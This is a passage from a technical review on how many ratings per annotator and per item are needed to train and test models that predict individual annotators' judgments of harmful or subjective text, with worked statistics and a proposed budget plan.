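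The number of ratings per annotator varies so much in MD-Agreement that no single row of the table suits everyone. A developer could give every annotator an offset and reserve separate heads for the few with a thousand ratings or more. A neater solution is to build each head from shared weights plus a personal correction, with a penalty on the correction. Heads would then stay close to the shared weights for annotators with few ratings and could differ much more for those with many. This would remove the main weakness of separate heads, but none of these comparisons includes it.

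## How many ratings per annotator the experiments call for

The boundaries in the rule above are rough because few researchers have varied the number of ratings per annotator in a controlled way. Sarumi and colleagues did, and their models kept improving until each person had supplied a couple of hundred ratings. Lowmanstone and colleagues compared annotators who had supplied many ratings with those who had supplied few, and found no significant difference in how accurately algorithms predicted their ratings. The two studies could lead a developer to opposite conclusions about whether to collect more ratings from each person.

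### Adding ratings for the same annotators

Sarumi and colleagues cut their seven corpora into smaller artificial datasets. To isolate the effect of ratings per annotator, they used a fixed group of annotators from each corpus: all three in ArMIS, all six in HS-Brexit, all eight in ConvAbuse, and 14 in each of the four larger corpora. They also ran trials with groups of 50 on GoEmotions, MD-Agreement and the Reddit verdicts. Over 1,260 trials, they raised the number of ratings per annotator in steps of 10%, stopping at the number given by the least active annotator in the group.

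Gain is the percentage by which a model's F1 on individual ratings exceeds the text-only model's. In a sample balanced across the corpora, the correlation between ratings per annotator and gain was 0.47, so the number of ratings explains about a fifth of the variation in gain (0.47² ≈ 0.22). With the best model for each corpus, gains on most corpora levelled off after "a couple hundred annotations".

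That figure is read from a plot with coarse steps. Each HS-Brexit annotator rated 1,120 tweets, so a 10% step is 112 ratings; on ArMIS it is 94. A plateau at 200 therefore falls at only the second or third point on those curves. The curves have no points between 0 and about 90, so the trials can't show whether a model given 10 or 40 ratings per annotator would already have beaten the text-only model on these datasets.

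The results on the full corpora give a little evidence about how many ratings a model needs from each annotator. The gains below are calculated from the published scores of the best model on each corpus.

| Corpus | Mean ratings per annotator | Gain in F1 over the text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit verdicts | 46.5 | 13.3% |
| MD-Agreement | 66 | 6.4% |
| ArMIS | 943 | 1.3% |
| HS-Brexit | 1,120 | 13.1% |
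| ConvAbuse | 1,521 | 3.1% |
| GoEmotions | 2,576 | 2.3% |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 4,807 | 11.7% |

Across these seven corpora, the correlation between ratings per annotator and gain is only 0.05, and the largest gain came where annotators had the fewest ratings. So more data stopped helping at roughly a couple of hundred ratings per annotator, and models can benefit from far fewer. The weak correlation also means that nobody can predict the gain on a new dataset from its ratings per annotator alone.

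If the same six people each supply twice as many ratings, the model also trains on twice as many ratings in total. Comparing each model with a text-only model removes much of the effect of the larger total, but probably not all of it, because a better text model also makes each annotator's offset easier to estimate.

Sarumi and colleagues studied corpus size in a separate set of 1,670 trials, varying the number of annotators. In datasets with 18 annotators or fewer, the gain correlated weakly with the number of annotators (0.16) and dataset size (0.18), and more strongly with the number of ratings per annotator (0.42). In datasets with more than 18 annotators, they found no significant correlations.

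The number of ratings per annotator may still matter when there are more than 18 annotators. Only GoEmotions and the Reddit verdicts had a series of trials above that number. The gain was small on GoEmotions, which has thousands of ratings per person, and large on the Reddit verdicts, which have few, so pooling the two could easily hide an upward trend within each.

All of these correlations have *p*-values of 0.001 or less, but the evidence is weaker than those values imply because trials on the same corpus share texts and annotators. Sarumi and colleagues call the work exploratory and note that many of the trials used only a few group sizes.

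The correlation with ratings per annotator was 0.40 for the user token and 0.35 for the composite embedding, a difference too small to establish that a shortage of ratings hurts the token more. Distinguishing the two correlations would take more than 2,000 trials per model, assuming independent trials, and the study had 2,930 across all models.

### Comparing different annotators

Lowmanstone and colleagues trained 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and used a regression to relate the error on each annotator to two properties of that annotator. One is the disagreement score described earlier, the average share of other raters who gave a different rating. The other is sparsity, the share of the dataset's texts that the annotator did not rate. The regression is

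$$Y_{mda} = \alpha_{md} + \beta_D Z^D_{da} + \beta_S Z^S_{da} + \gamma Z^C_{da} + \varepsilon_{mda}$$

Here $Y_{mda}$ is the mean squared error of algorithm *m* on annotator *a* in dataset *d*, divided by the squared range of the rating scale. The term $\alpha_{md}$ accounts for each algorithm's overall performance on each dataset, so the other coefficients compare annotators within the same dataset. The three *Z* terms are the annotator's disagreement, sparsity and number of test ratings (on a log scale), each in standard deviations from the dataset's mean.

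| | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement ($\beta_D$) | 0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 | below 0.001 |
| Sparsity ($\beta_S$) | 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 | 0.158 |

If the ratings and predictions are all yes or no, a coefficient of 0.025 means 2.5 more errors per 100 predictions for each standard deviation of disagreement. For sparsity, the upper end of the interval is 0.3 more errors per 100. So if predictions were much worse on average for sparse annotators in these datasets, the study very likely had enough data to detect it.

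Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that people who care about privacy can withhold ratings without much loss of accuracy. They concede that their study is correlational and can't confirm this, since they never removed anyone's ratings to measure the effect.

### How both results can hold

Sarumi and colleagues varied how much data a model had about the same people, whereas Lowmanstone and colleagues compared people like Ana, who rated everything, with people like Emil, who rated one comment. Ana and Emil may differ in other ways too. For example, people who rate 400 comments may start to rush, which would make them harder to predict and cancel out the benefit of having more data on them. A study could measure how much Ana's ratings help a model predict her by removing some of them, but not by comparing her with Emil.

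The two studies also measure different outcomes. The correlation of 0.47 is with gain over a text-only model, while the regression explains raw error. If Emil's views are typical, a model can predict him well from very few of his ratings, so his low error is weak evidence about whether more ratings would help the model predict someone else.

The prediction task was easier in the regression study as well. Lowmanstone and colleagues made sure that every text had at least one rating in the training data, so an algorithm could use other people's ratings of a comment to predict Dev's. Several of their algorithms use only patterns in the rating matrix, not the text. New comments have no ratings from other people, so Dev's ratings of earlier comments matter more.

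Two of the 15 algorithms predict the dataset's average rating or the item's average, whoever the annotator is, so more ratings from Dev can hardly improve their predictions for him. This explains little of the result, though, because leaving out the whole family of averaging algorithms made no significant difference.

The control for test ratings may matter more. The test set is a nearly random 5% of the ratings, so people with many training ratings usually have many test ratings too. If error falls with the logarithm of the number of ratings, as it often does in learning curves, the control could account for part of the benefit that the sparsity coefficient was meant to measure.

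The regression also weights each annotator in proportion to their number of test ratings. Someone with 400 ratings has about 20 in the test set and counts ten times as much as someone with 40. This makes the estimates more stable but puts most of the weight on people whose learning curves may already be flat.

A standard deviation of sparsity also corresponds to different numbers of ratings in different datasets. Lowmanstone and colleagues sampled at most 10,000 texts and 500 annotators per dataset, which makes one standard deviation about 1,150 ratings in the Gab Hate Corpus. The average annotator has only 1.7 ratings in ten emotion datasets and only 4.4 in the ten datasets from Measuring Hate Speech. Eight other datasets are fully crossed, so sparsity varies only through the random split. These 28 datasets hold only about a fifth of all the ratings, so they dilute the result but don't determine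 it.

Even a perfect comparison would probably find a small effect. In the earlier example with τ² = 0.2 and σ² = 0.8, partial pooling has an error of 0.833 with 20 ratings and 0.804 with 200. The total variance in that example is 1, but yes-or-no ratings have a variance of at most 0.25, so the difference for them would be at most 0.007. The difference between 200 and 2,000 ratings would be below 0.001. A sparsity coefficient of 0.001 is therefore compatible with a model that benefits a great deal from each person's first 20 ratings.

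To find out how many ratings are enough, researchers need to vary the amount of data for the same annotators and measure the gain over a text-only model, as Sarumi and colleagues did. The regression is better suited to identifying whom existing algorithms predict badly. In its results, these are people who disagree with others, and extra ratings should help most with them.

### Why dissenters need more ratings

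The offset model shows why. Take one annotator whose severity is exactly the group average and another who is two standard deviations away from it. With the same variances as before, their expected squared errors under partial pooling are:

| Ratings from the annotator | Average annotator | Dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

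The average annotator's own ratings don't improve the prediction, because the group's prediction is already as good as it can be. They only add noise, at most 0.05. The dissenter starts with twice the average annotator's error, and it takes 20 ratings to bring that error within 0.05 of the minimum, which cuts it almost in half.

The prediction error for the average annotator after four ratings is the same as for the dissenter after 20. If the sparse annotators in a dataset were average and the prolific ones were dissenters, the extra ratings would seem to have no effect when raw errors were compared. Lowmanstone and colleagues control for disagreement, which should remove most of this problem. But the control works poorly for annotators with only two or three training ratings, because their disagreement scores are mostly noise.

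A model may need even more ratings from real dissenters than the table suggests if their disagreement depends on the topic. If they simply rate carelessly, no number of ratings will help.

Direct evidence on dissenters is limited. AART roughly halved the accuracy gap between frequent dissenters and everyone else on MD-Agreement, but Mokhberian and colleagues didn't vary the number of ratings in that test. In *Controversy and Conformity*, Kanclerz, Figas and colleagues (2021) found that using each person's earlier ratings raised F1 for the "aggressive" class from 21.3 to 44.0 on the tenth of Wikipedia comments that divided annotators most. The gain was much smaller on comments that most people agreed about. The paper didn't report gains separately for people who often dissent.

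### Provisional ranges

Simple models level off much earlier than a couple of hundred ratings. Kanclerz, Karanowski and colleagues (2023), in *PALS*, tested a linear model that learns one bias for each annotator and one for each word, using fixed text features. They started from a base set of ratings and added one rating per annotator at a time, up to 14, retraining the model at each step. With randomly chosen texts or better ones, most of the improvement came early:

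- On Wikipedia comments rated for aggression, F1 rose fastest over the first five ratings and barely changed after about ten.
- On comments rated for toxicity, it levelled off at about eight.
- On Unhealthy Conversations, a set of newspaper comments with eight labels such as "hostile" and "sarcastic", it levelled off at about 12.

These curves show raw F1, with no text-only model for comparison. Each step added thousands of ratings to the Wikipedia training sets, so some of the rise may come from a better text model. The description is also unclear about whether the annotators used for testing already had ratings in the base set. If they did, the true number of ratings per annotator is higher.

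*Controversy and Conformity* includes a text-only baseline. Its simplest personal model adds a few numbers that describe how often an annotator sides with the majority. A single rating per person helped, and gains beyond 15 were very small. A larger model, which takes the text and rating of every comment a person rated as input, did best with 18 ratings and 5,772 input features. It can use so many features with so few ratings because all annotators share the weights on them. The number of ratings needed depends on how much the model has to learn from each person separately.

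The following ranges are inferences from these studies and the break-even formulas. No experiment has tested all three types of model on the same harm data.

| Model | Ratings per annotator before a gain is likely | Where the gain levels off | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset with partial pooling | 1 to 5 | 10 to 20 | Curves up to 14 and 20 ratings on Wikipedia comments |
| User token or other flexible embedding | About 20 to 50 | 100 to 300 | Scaling trials, and gains on corpora averaging 46.5 and 66 ratings |
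| Separate heads | Several hundred | 1,000 or more | Break-even formula, and weak results for sparse annotators |

The lower limit for the user token is the least certain number in the table, because the averages on MD-Agreement and the Reddit verdicts include some very active people. For separate heads, no published curve has enough detail at the low end. When Sarumi and colleagues varied the number of annotators on GoEmotions, heads started well behind the user token and caught up as the data grew, which is consistent with the higher range for heads.

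All three ranges assume that annotators see plenty of disputed comments. If only one comment in ten is contentious, 200 ratings include about 20 that reveal much about how a person differs from the group, and a model may need several times the number of ratings in the table.

### Running a learning curve on new data

A team that already has many ratings from some annotators can replace these ranges with its own numbers by running the experiment below. The experiment removes some of the ratings from only a few annotators at a time, for the reasons given in the discussion of DICES-350.

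1. Set aside a fifth of the items, with all their ratings, as a test set. Use the same test set throughout.
2. Find the annotators with enough training ratings to reach the top of the curve, and divide them randomly into five groups.
3. Thin one group's training ratings to 5 per person, then 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on. Each larger set should contain the smaller one. Leave everyone else's ratings alone.
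4. At each step, train a text-only model, an offset model and the candidate model on the same ratings, with the same encoder.
5. For each person in the thinned group, subtract the candidate's error from the text-only model's error, and average these gains over people. Do the same for the offset model.
6. Repeat this for the other four groups.
7. Plot the average gain against the number of ratings, with a separate line for the third of annotators who disagree with others most. Compute their disagreement from their full training ratings, so that thinning doesn't change who is in the group.

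Doubling the number of ratings at each step puts most of the points on the steep part of the curve, whereas steps of 10% would put most of them on the plateau.

The break-even number is the smallest number of ratings at which the whole confidence interval for the gain is above zero. The plateau begins where doubling the number of ratings again adds too little to the gain to justify the expense. If the candidate doesn't beat the offset model anywhere on the curve, the team can use the offset model and stop collecting ratings much earlier.

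On the filtered DICES-350, the steps could be 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 280 ratings per annotator. With three models and five groups, these seven steps would require 105 training runs. Sarumi and colleagues report about 15 minutes per model on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so all the runs would take about 26 hours on a similar setup.

The 104 annotators would have 7,280 test ratings in total. If the candidate and the text-only model disagree on 16% of these, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about half a percentage point. The real uncertainty is larger because all the ratings come from 70 conversations, so confidence intervals should come from resampling both annotators and conversations.

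Many teams will run out of ratings before the curve flattens. The earlier formula for an offset with partial pooling can then project the rest of it:

$$\text{gain}(n) = G\,\frac{n}{n+h}$$

where *G* is the largest possible gain and *h*, equal to σ²/τ², is the number of ratings at which the model has reached half of it. Other models won't follow this curve exactly, but it is a reasonable first fit. Suppose a team measures a gain of 2.0 points with 20 ratings and 3.2 points with 80. Solving for the two unknowns gives *G* = 4 and *h* = 20. Doubling everyone's ratings from 80 to 160 would then add only about 0.4 points.

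Such a projection depends on the accuracy of its two measurements, and it describes people who were willing to rate at least 80 items. If they differ from people who stopped after 10, the curve may be wrong for annotators with few ratings, the group the team most needs to plan for. Paying a small random sample of that group to continue would test this directly.

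## How many ratings per item to buy with a fixed budget

A team that knows how many ratings it wants from each annotator still has to decide which items the annotators should rate. As in the audit, the total number of ratings equals both *I* × *k* and *A* × *n*, but here the total is a fixed budget *B*.

Suppose 100 annotators supply 20,000 ratings of 4,000 items, so that each item has 5 ratings (*k*) and each annotator gives 200 (*n*). If the total number of ratings stays fixed, doubling the number of items cuts *k* to 2.5 without changing *n*, and doubling the number of annotators cuts *n* to 100 without changing *k*. Collecting more ratings per item therefore reduces the number of different items, not the number of ratings per annotator. After the team has used a learning curve to choose *n*, which also determines the number of annotators, it can still buy ratings for 20,000 items with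 one rating each, 4,000 with five, or 200 with a hundred.

### What the majority of a small panel is worth

Suppose 60% of the population would find a comment harmful. The probability that most of three randomly chosen annotators call it harmful is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, so their majority vote differs from the population's about a third of the time. The table gives the chance that the panel's majority matches the population's.

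| Ratings per item (*k*) | 55% find it harmful | 60% find it harmful | 80% find it harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 65% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 68% | 94% |
| 11 | 63% | 75% | 99% |
| 101 | 84% | 98% | over 99% |

For a comment that splits annotators 60–40, going from three ratings to five hardly improves the chance of identifying the majority view. It takes about 65 ratings to get the majority right 95% of the time. Small panels also hide disagreement, since three annotators will rate such a comment unanimously 28% of the time.

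The majority is therefore harder to beat on DICES than on a corpus with three ratings per item. Suppose a baseline predicts each person's rating from the majority vote of the other raters, with coin flips for ties. On comments that split raters 60–40, it is right 52% of the time with two other raters and almost 60% of the time with 103, as in the filtered DICES-350. A per-annotator model that is right 56% of the time on both datasets would beat the majority on the first and lose to it on the second.

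Scoring against majority labels has a similar problem. On comments that split the population 60–40, a classifier that always predicted the population's majority would score only 65% if each comment had three votes, but 98% if each had as many as in DICES. Against individual ratings, it would score 60% in both cases. The majority-label model also trains on these unreliable labels, but this does less damage because a text classifier averages over many similar comments.

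### What overlap buys

Shared comments help a model tell a lenient annotator from one who happened to see milder comments. The offset model shows how much overlap this takes. Suppose there is no text model, and the item mean has to come from the other *k* − 1 ratings. Their average has an error variance of (τ² + σ²)/(*k* − 1), because it contains the other annotators' offsets as well as their noise. Adding this to the noise in Dev's own ratings changes the break-even condition to

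$$n > \frac{\sigma^2 + (\tau^2+\sigma^2)/(k-1)}{\tau^2}$$

With τ² = 0.2 and σ² = 0.8 as before, a raw offset breaks even at 9 ratings per annotator when *k* is 2, at 5.25 when *k* is 5, and at just over 4 when *k* is 104. Most of the benefit comes from the first few ratings per item. The formula assumes that Dev shares each item with a different random set of people. If he always shares items with the same four people, their offsets never average out, and the model learns only how he compares with them.

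Shared items also link the severity estimates of annotators who have no item in common, as the reference comments do in the Rasch model. Some training methods, such as AART's contrastive loss and clustering by agreement, need shared items.

In *QuMAB*, Zhang, Lian and colleagues make a related argument about images and video. They argue that when separate groups of annotators label separate samples, the overlap is too small to establish a reliable consensus. Their model gives each annotator a learned vector and passes all the vectors through a shared attention layer before they interact with the image. The layer is meant to keep annotators with little data from drifting too far from the group. Their datasets have about 1,000 to 5,000 labels per annotator, far more than most harm datasets have.

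### Why a text encoder needs less overlap

Matrix factorisation, a standard method in recommender systems, predicts a rating from two learned vectors, one for the annotator and one for the comment. In its pure form it does not use the text, so it learns about a comment only from that comment's ratings. With one rating per comment, the model can reproduce all the training ratings by adjusting only the comment vectors, whatever the annotators are like.

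If the team assigned the comments at random, the model could still learn something about Dev's severity from his overall flagging rate. But it couldn't learn that he is lenient about political insults, because nothing would identify which comments were political insults. Collecting more ratings per comment helps only gradually. With ten numbers to learn per comment, 4,000 comments require 40,000 numbers, twice the budget of 20,000 ratings. The method also can't predict how anyone would rate a newly posted comment.

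A text encoder replaces the item vectors with a function that computes a vector from the words. If Ana rates one comment calling for a group's deportation and Dev rates another, the two comments get similar vectors, so the model can compare the two people although they share no item. In the offset example above, a text model with an error variance of 0.4 is as useful for estimating Dev's offset as 2.5 other ratings of each comment. As explained earlier, a text encoder can't substitute for shared items when each group of annotators sees its own topic, so a team that reduces overlap should still assign items at random.

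### Letting the model choose which ratings to buy

In active learning, a model trained on the ratings bought so far selects the next ones to buy. Researchers usually simulate this by hiding the ratings in a finished dataset and revealing each one when the model selects it.

Wang and Plank (2023), in *ACTOR*, did this with per-annotator heads on HS-Brexit and the Gab Hate Corpus. They tried five ways to select ratings:

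- at random;
- by the uncertainty of one annotator's head about an item;
- by the uncertainty of all the heads' combined output;
- by how much the heads' predicted votes differ;
- by the sum of individual and combined uncertainty.

F1 began to level off after about 25 of 90 rounds, when the model had used around 30% of the data. In one example, selecting by differences between votes gave an F1 of 52.3 measured against the majority label, and training on all the data gave 55.8. This 3.5-point gap is larger than many of the differences between models discussed earlier, though Wang and Plank call the performance comparable. Selecting by uncertainty in the combined output worked well on both datasets, while selecting by individual uncertainty worked well only on the Gab corpus.

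At least part of the 70% saving doesn't depend on how the ratings are selected. On the Gab corpus, the five methods, including random selection, had no obvious difference in F1 against the majority label, so a team that bought a random 30% of those ratings might have done about as well on that measure. Thirty percent is also still a lot of ratings per person, roughly 200 to 300 on HS-Brexit and over 1,000 on Gab, which fits the earlier finding that models level off at a couple of hundred.

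Wang and Plank also compared buying every available rating for a few items with buying one rating each for more items. Buying every rating generally did better, though they describe the result as preliminary and give no figures. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2014 paper by Lin, Mausam and Weld that recommends more items with one rating each for training data. The two recommendations may suit different models, because a classifier that predicts one label for everyone needs varied text, while a model with a separate head for each annotator also needs examples of disagreement.

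**Choosing the annotator as well as the item.** In *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024) select an item, at random or by the model's uncertainty, and then choose one annotator to rate it. They compared choosing the annotator at random with three rules for finding diverse views. The rules pick the annotator who has most often used the rarest label so far, the one whose previous items least resemble the new item, or the one least similar to the other available annotators. The baseline was ordinary active learning, which collects all the ratings of each selected item.

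The table shows the share of the full dataset's ratings that had not been bought when each model reached its best validation score. The ranges cover the different selection rules.

| Dataset | Mean ratings per item | Saved by buying one rating per selected item | Saved by buying all its ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 (safety) | 73 | 30–38% | 0.1% |
| Tweets rated for moral values (care) | 4 | 0.4–6% | 0.2–13% |
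| Measuring Hate Speech (dehumanisation) | 3 | 3–63% | 25–60% |

On DICES, choosing annotators at random saved 36.8% of the ratings, almost as much as the 38.2% saved by the best selection rule. Most of the saving therefore came from not buying all 73 ratings of every conversation, rather than from how the annotators were chosen. Judging by the batch size that van der Meer and colleagues describe, each round added one rating for every training conversation, so the best model had seen about 45 ratings per conversation, still far more than most teams can afford.

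The rules did somewhat help the annotators whom the models predicted worst. Among the worst-predicted tenth of DICES annotators for each model, F1 was 18.4 with the best rule, 16.7 with random annotators and 12.3 with full training.

On the moral-values data, choosing annotators saved almost nothing. On hate speech, buying all the ratings of randomly chosen comments saved 60%, without any selection of annotators or comments. Selecting uncertain comments reduced the saving to between 3% and 8% when the model bought one rating at a time. Van der Meer and colleagues attribute the weak results to the small pool for each item. A simulation can only reveal ratings that exist, and with three or four per item there are few annotators to choose from.

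Seeking out annotators who disagree can also distort the data. Late in training, random selection matched the true spread of ratings on 64% of DICES conversations. Picking the annotator least similar to the others matched it on only 17%, mostly because it made annotators seem more divided than they were.

These experiments also used a model that predicts the same distribution of ratings for everyone, so they don't show how many ratings a model needs to predict Dev's. And a team collecting new data can't know that its validation score has peaked until it has paid for more ratings.

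When a form asks several questions about each text, a team can also save money by leaving some out. *Towards Model-Based Data Acquisition for Subjective Multi-Task NLP Problems* (Kanclerz, Bielaniewicz et al., 2023) trains a network on a small set of texts with several ratings each. For each new text, the network predicts which questions at least a certain share of people would answer with something other than "no". Annotators answer only those questions, and the system fills in "no" for everyone on the rest. This reduced the number of annotations by up to 40% on three datasets, including Measuring Hate Speech.

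Kanclerz and colleagues describe the loss of knowledge as negligible, but their measure counts only questions that reach the threshold. If the threshold is 20% and one annotator in ten finds a comment dehumanising, filling in "no" for everyone counts as a saving, although it erases the "yes" answers that a per-annotator model most needs. A team building such a model should set the threshold very low, or keep asking a random sample of the skipped questions.

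### Ratings per item in a test set

Several recent studies recommend many more ratings per test item than the usual three to five. They examine how reliably a test can show that one model is better than another.

Homan and colleagues simulated a model whose answers follow the same distribution as people's, and a second model with a small flaw. They measured how often a significance test detected the difference. When the score was the gap between a model's average answer and the human average, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in total. With a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could work better than adding more items.

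In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulation to categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". They mixed 30% random noise into the flawed model's answer probabilities and looked for the smallest budget that was enough to detect the flaw. The table shows that budget for two scores, accuracy against the majority vote and total variation, which is the distance between the full distributions of answers. D3code is a set of 4,554 texts that people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness.

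| Data behind the simulation | Majority-vote accuracy: ratings needed (best *k*) | Total variation: ratings needed (best *k*) |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3code | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |

A larger *k* makes accuracy less sensitive because the simulated models also give *k* answers per item, which are combined by vote. With enough answers, the flawed model's most frequent answer is usually right, which hides the noise. Total variation compares whole distributions, so it still detects the noise. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) therefore recommend buying more items to test agreement with the majority, and more ratings per item, often over ten, to capture the range of opinion.

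The totals in the last column are less practical than they look. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only eight comments, which is enough in the simulation because the flaw affects every item in the same way. A real classifier may fail only on sarcasm or one dialect, and eight comments could easily include neither. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explore other kinds of flaw.

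These simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, instead resampled real annotators and kept track of who rated what. On DICES-350, accuracy needed 5,000 ratings at 40 per item, compared with 1,000 ratings at one per item in the earlier study. The follow-up also added noise in a different way, so tracking annotators isn't the only possible cause of the difference. The best *k* depends on details of the simulation, even for the same score on the same dataset.

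In the data of Kumar and colleagues, the same small panel of people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When their simulation kept these panels together, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 for accuracy and from 500 to 1,000 for F1. A strict panel shifts all 20 of its comments in the same direction, so its errors don't cancel within the batch. A team can avoid much of this by giving each comment a different random set of annotators.

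Some evidence favors collecting one rating per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that human evaluations ranked systems more consistently with one rating on each of *n* documents than with two ratings on each of *n*/2 documents.

A per-annotator model has different needs again. If the test asks whether the model predicts Dev's rating, his rating is the correct answer and nobody has to estimate a majority. Extra ratings on the same item still help, but less than ratings on new items, because an unusual comment affects the results for everyone who rated it. If the model's gains on the same item have a correlation of ρ between annotators, *T* test ratings are worth only

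$$\frac{T}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, an invented but modest value, 4,000 ratings are worth about 3,100 at four per item and only 370 at 100 per item.

### Dividing 20,000 ratings

Suppose a team wants to model known annotators with a user token or another flexible embedding, whose performance levels off at around 100 to 300 ratings per person. The team hires 80 people to give 250 ratings each, 200 for training and 50 for testing. In both the training and test sets, everyone rates a small shared set of items, and random pairs or groups of four rate the rest.

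| Part | Items | Ratings per item | Ratings per annotator | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training core | 40 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 |
| Training spread | 6,400 | 2 | 160 | 12,800 |
| Test core | 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Test spread | 600 | 4 | 30 | 2,400 |
| **Total** | 7,060 | | 250 | 20,000 |

A core is a cheap way to get overlap because the number of pairs of annotators who rate the same item grows with the square of *k*. The next table compares this plan with simpler ways to spend the same budget on the same 80 people.

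| Design | Different items | Co-rated items per pair of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates everything | 250 | 250 |
| Five ratings per item | 4,000 | 13 |
| One rating per item | 20,000 | 0 |
| Core plus spread | 7,060 | 63 |

The plan has more texts than the design with five ratings per item, and it has about five times as much overlap. But nearly all the overlap is on 60 items, so the training core should cover the main topics and levels of severity and include plenty of comments that people disagreed about in a pilot.

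Forty core items are enough to estimate an annotator's severity. With τ² = 0.2 and σ² = 0.8, partial pooling would put a weight of 0.91 on the annotator's own core ratings, even without their other 160 ratings. Doubling the core would raise the weight to 0.95 but use another 3,200 ratings, which could instead cover 1,600 of the thinly rated texts.

Whether the training spread should have one or two ratings per item is harder to settle. Using one would double the number of texts to 12,800. With two, the training data would capture some of the disagreement between annotators about the same text, and a contrastive loss could be applied outside the core. No study has compared the two options for per-annotator models on harm data, so two is a compromise between the recommendations of Lin and colleagues and of Wang and Plank.

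The test spread should be a random sample of the comments the model will be used on, not a set chosen because a model misclassified them or was unsure about them. With four ratings per item, each annotator's rating leaves three others, whose majority vote can't tie on a yes-or-no question. The test core shows how the whole group splits on a comment. If the population splits 60–40, the majority of 80 ratings matches the population's majority about 97% of the time.

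The team should score the two parts of the test set separately. With ρ = 0.1, the spread's 2,400 ratings measure the average gain about as precisely as 1,850 independent ratings would. Pooling them with the core's 1,600 ratings would lower that equivalent to about 920, because 20 comments would supply 40% of the ratings. A team that only wants to predict individual annotators' ratings can drop the test core and buy four ratings each for 400 more items.

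The best core size depends on the number of annotators, since every annotator rates every core item. If the team instead hired 400 people for 50 ratings each, to learn more about how people vary, a training core of 40 items would use 16,000 of the 20,000 ratings. A core of ten items would use 4,000 and still put a weight of 0.71 on the core ratings alone.

Before fixing these numbers, the team can run a small pilot with many ratings per item. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) describes a check in which, for each possible *k*, the team draws *k* raters at random for every item, recomputes the agreement score, and repeats this 100 times. The smallest *k* at which the score stops varying much between draws is enough to measure agreement, but not necessarily to train a model.

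Buying the training spread in rounds also makes sense. After buying the core and the first half of the spread, the team can run the learning curve from the previous section. If the gain has flattened, the budget for the remaining 6,400 ratings would be better spent on new annotators or a larger test set.

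## Predicting a new annotator who has rated nothing

Hana is a new annotator who has rated nothing. An annotator's head or embedding changes only through training on that annotator's own ratings, so Hana's would stay at its random starting values.

How much accuracy a model loses on a new annotator depends on its design, as it does for annotators with few ratings. The loss is largest with a separate head for each annotator, because an untrained head's labels would be random, and smallest with an annotator offset, which can stay at zero. Label shares can't be computed because there are no ratings to average.

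The model therefore needs a fallback for Hana, and each of the usual ones depends on an assumption about her.

| Fallback | What Hana supplies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Group average, from a text-only model | Nothing | She resembles the people who rated the training data |
| Average embedding, the mean of all trained vectors | Nothing | A point midway between real annotators acts like a typical annotator |
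| Demographic profile | Age, gender, race, education | People with the same profile rate alike, and the training data has enough of them |
| Survey answers | Her attitudes and online experience | Stated attitudes predict ratings of particular comments |

The first two can give different probabilities. Suppose that half of the annotators have an offset of +2 in log-odds and half have −2, and that a comment has log-odds of 2 for someone with an offset of zero. The average embedding gives an 88% chance that Hana flags it. But half of the annotators have a 98% chance of flagging it and the other half have a 50% chance, so the chance for a randomly chosen annotator is 74%. A developer who wants that figure should average the annotators' predictions, not their embeddings.

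### Known and new annotators in *Beyond Demographics*

*Beyond Demographics* tests whether a demographic profile can replace ratings. It covers five tasks: rating the safety of chatbot replies (DICES-350), the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, and the intimacy and sentiment of tweets. The combined data contain 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, along with each annotator's age, gender, race and education.

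The researchers fine-tuned Meta's open-weight language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings. They gave it the text alone or the text with the annotator's profile, ID number, or both. They trained each version with 30 random seeds and measured macro F1.

They also split the data in two ways. In the instance split, the test texts are new but the annotators are known. In the annotator split, the test annotators are new, although other people's ratings of the same texts may be in the training data. The annotator split has 183 training and 53 test annotators for the offensiveness data, and 86 and 25 for the safety data.

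For known annotators, profiles improved predictions a little on all five tasks. IDs improved them much more, and adding the profile to the ID made no substantial difference. On texts that people disagreed about, IDs also brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the actual spread. A smaller check with another model, Mistral 7B, showed the same pattern for known annotators.

Adding IDs or profiles to the text improved predictions for new annotators negligibly at best. This is expected for IDs, because the model had never seen the new annotators' IDs. It is more surprising for profiles, because a model that had learned how older women tend to rate, for example, should have been able to apply that to an older woman it hadn't seen.

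**A profile can act as a hidden ID.** The researchers' explanation is that the model used rare profiles to recognise individuals. If Dev is the only Black man in his sixties with a college degree in the data, that combination appears only next to his ratings. The model can then learn his rating habits without learning anything about Black men, people in their sixties or graduates.

To test this, the researchers compared annotators whose profile was unique in the test set with those who had one of the most common profiles. Adding the profile clearly helped for the first group but did not consistently help for the second. If demographics were really linked to ratings, the profile should have helped for both groups, and the common profiles should have been easier to learn because more annotators had them.

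The researchers also raise the possibility that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their ratings more strongly. That could explain the gains on known annotators, but not why the gains disappeared on new ones.

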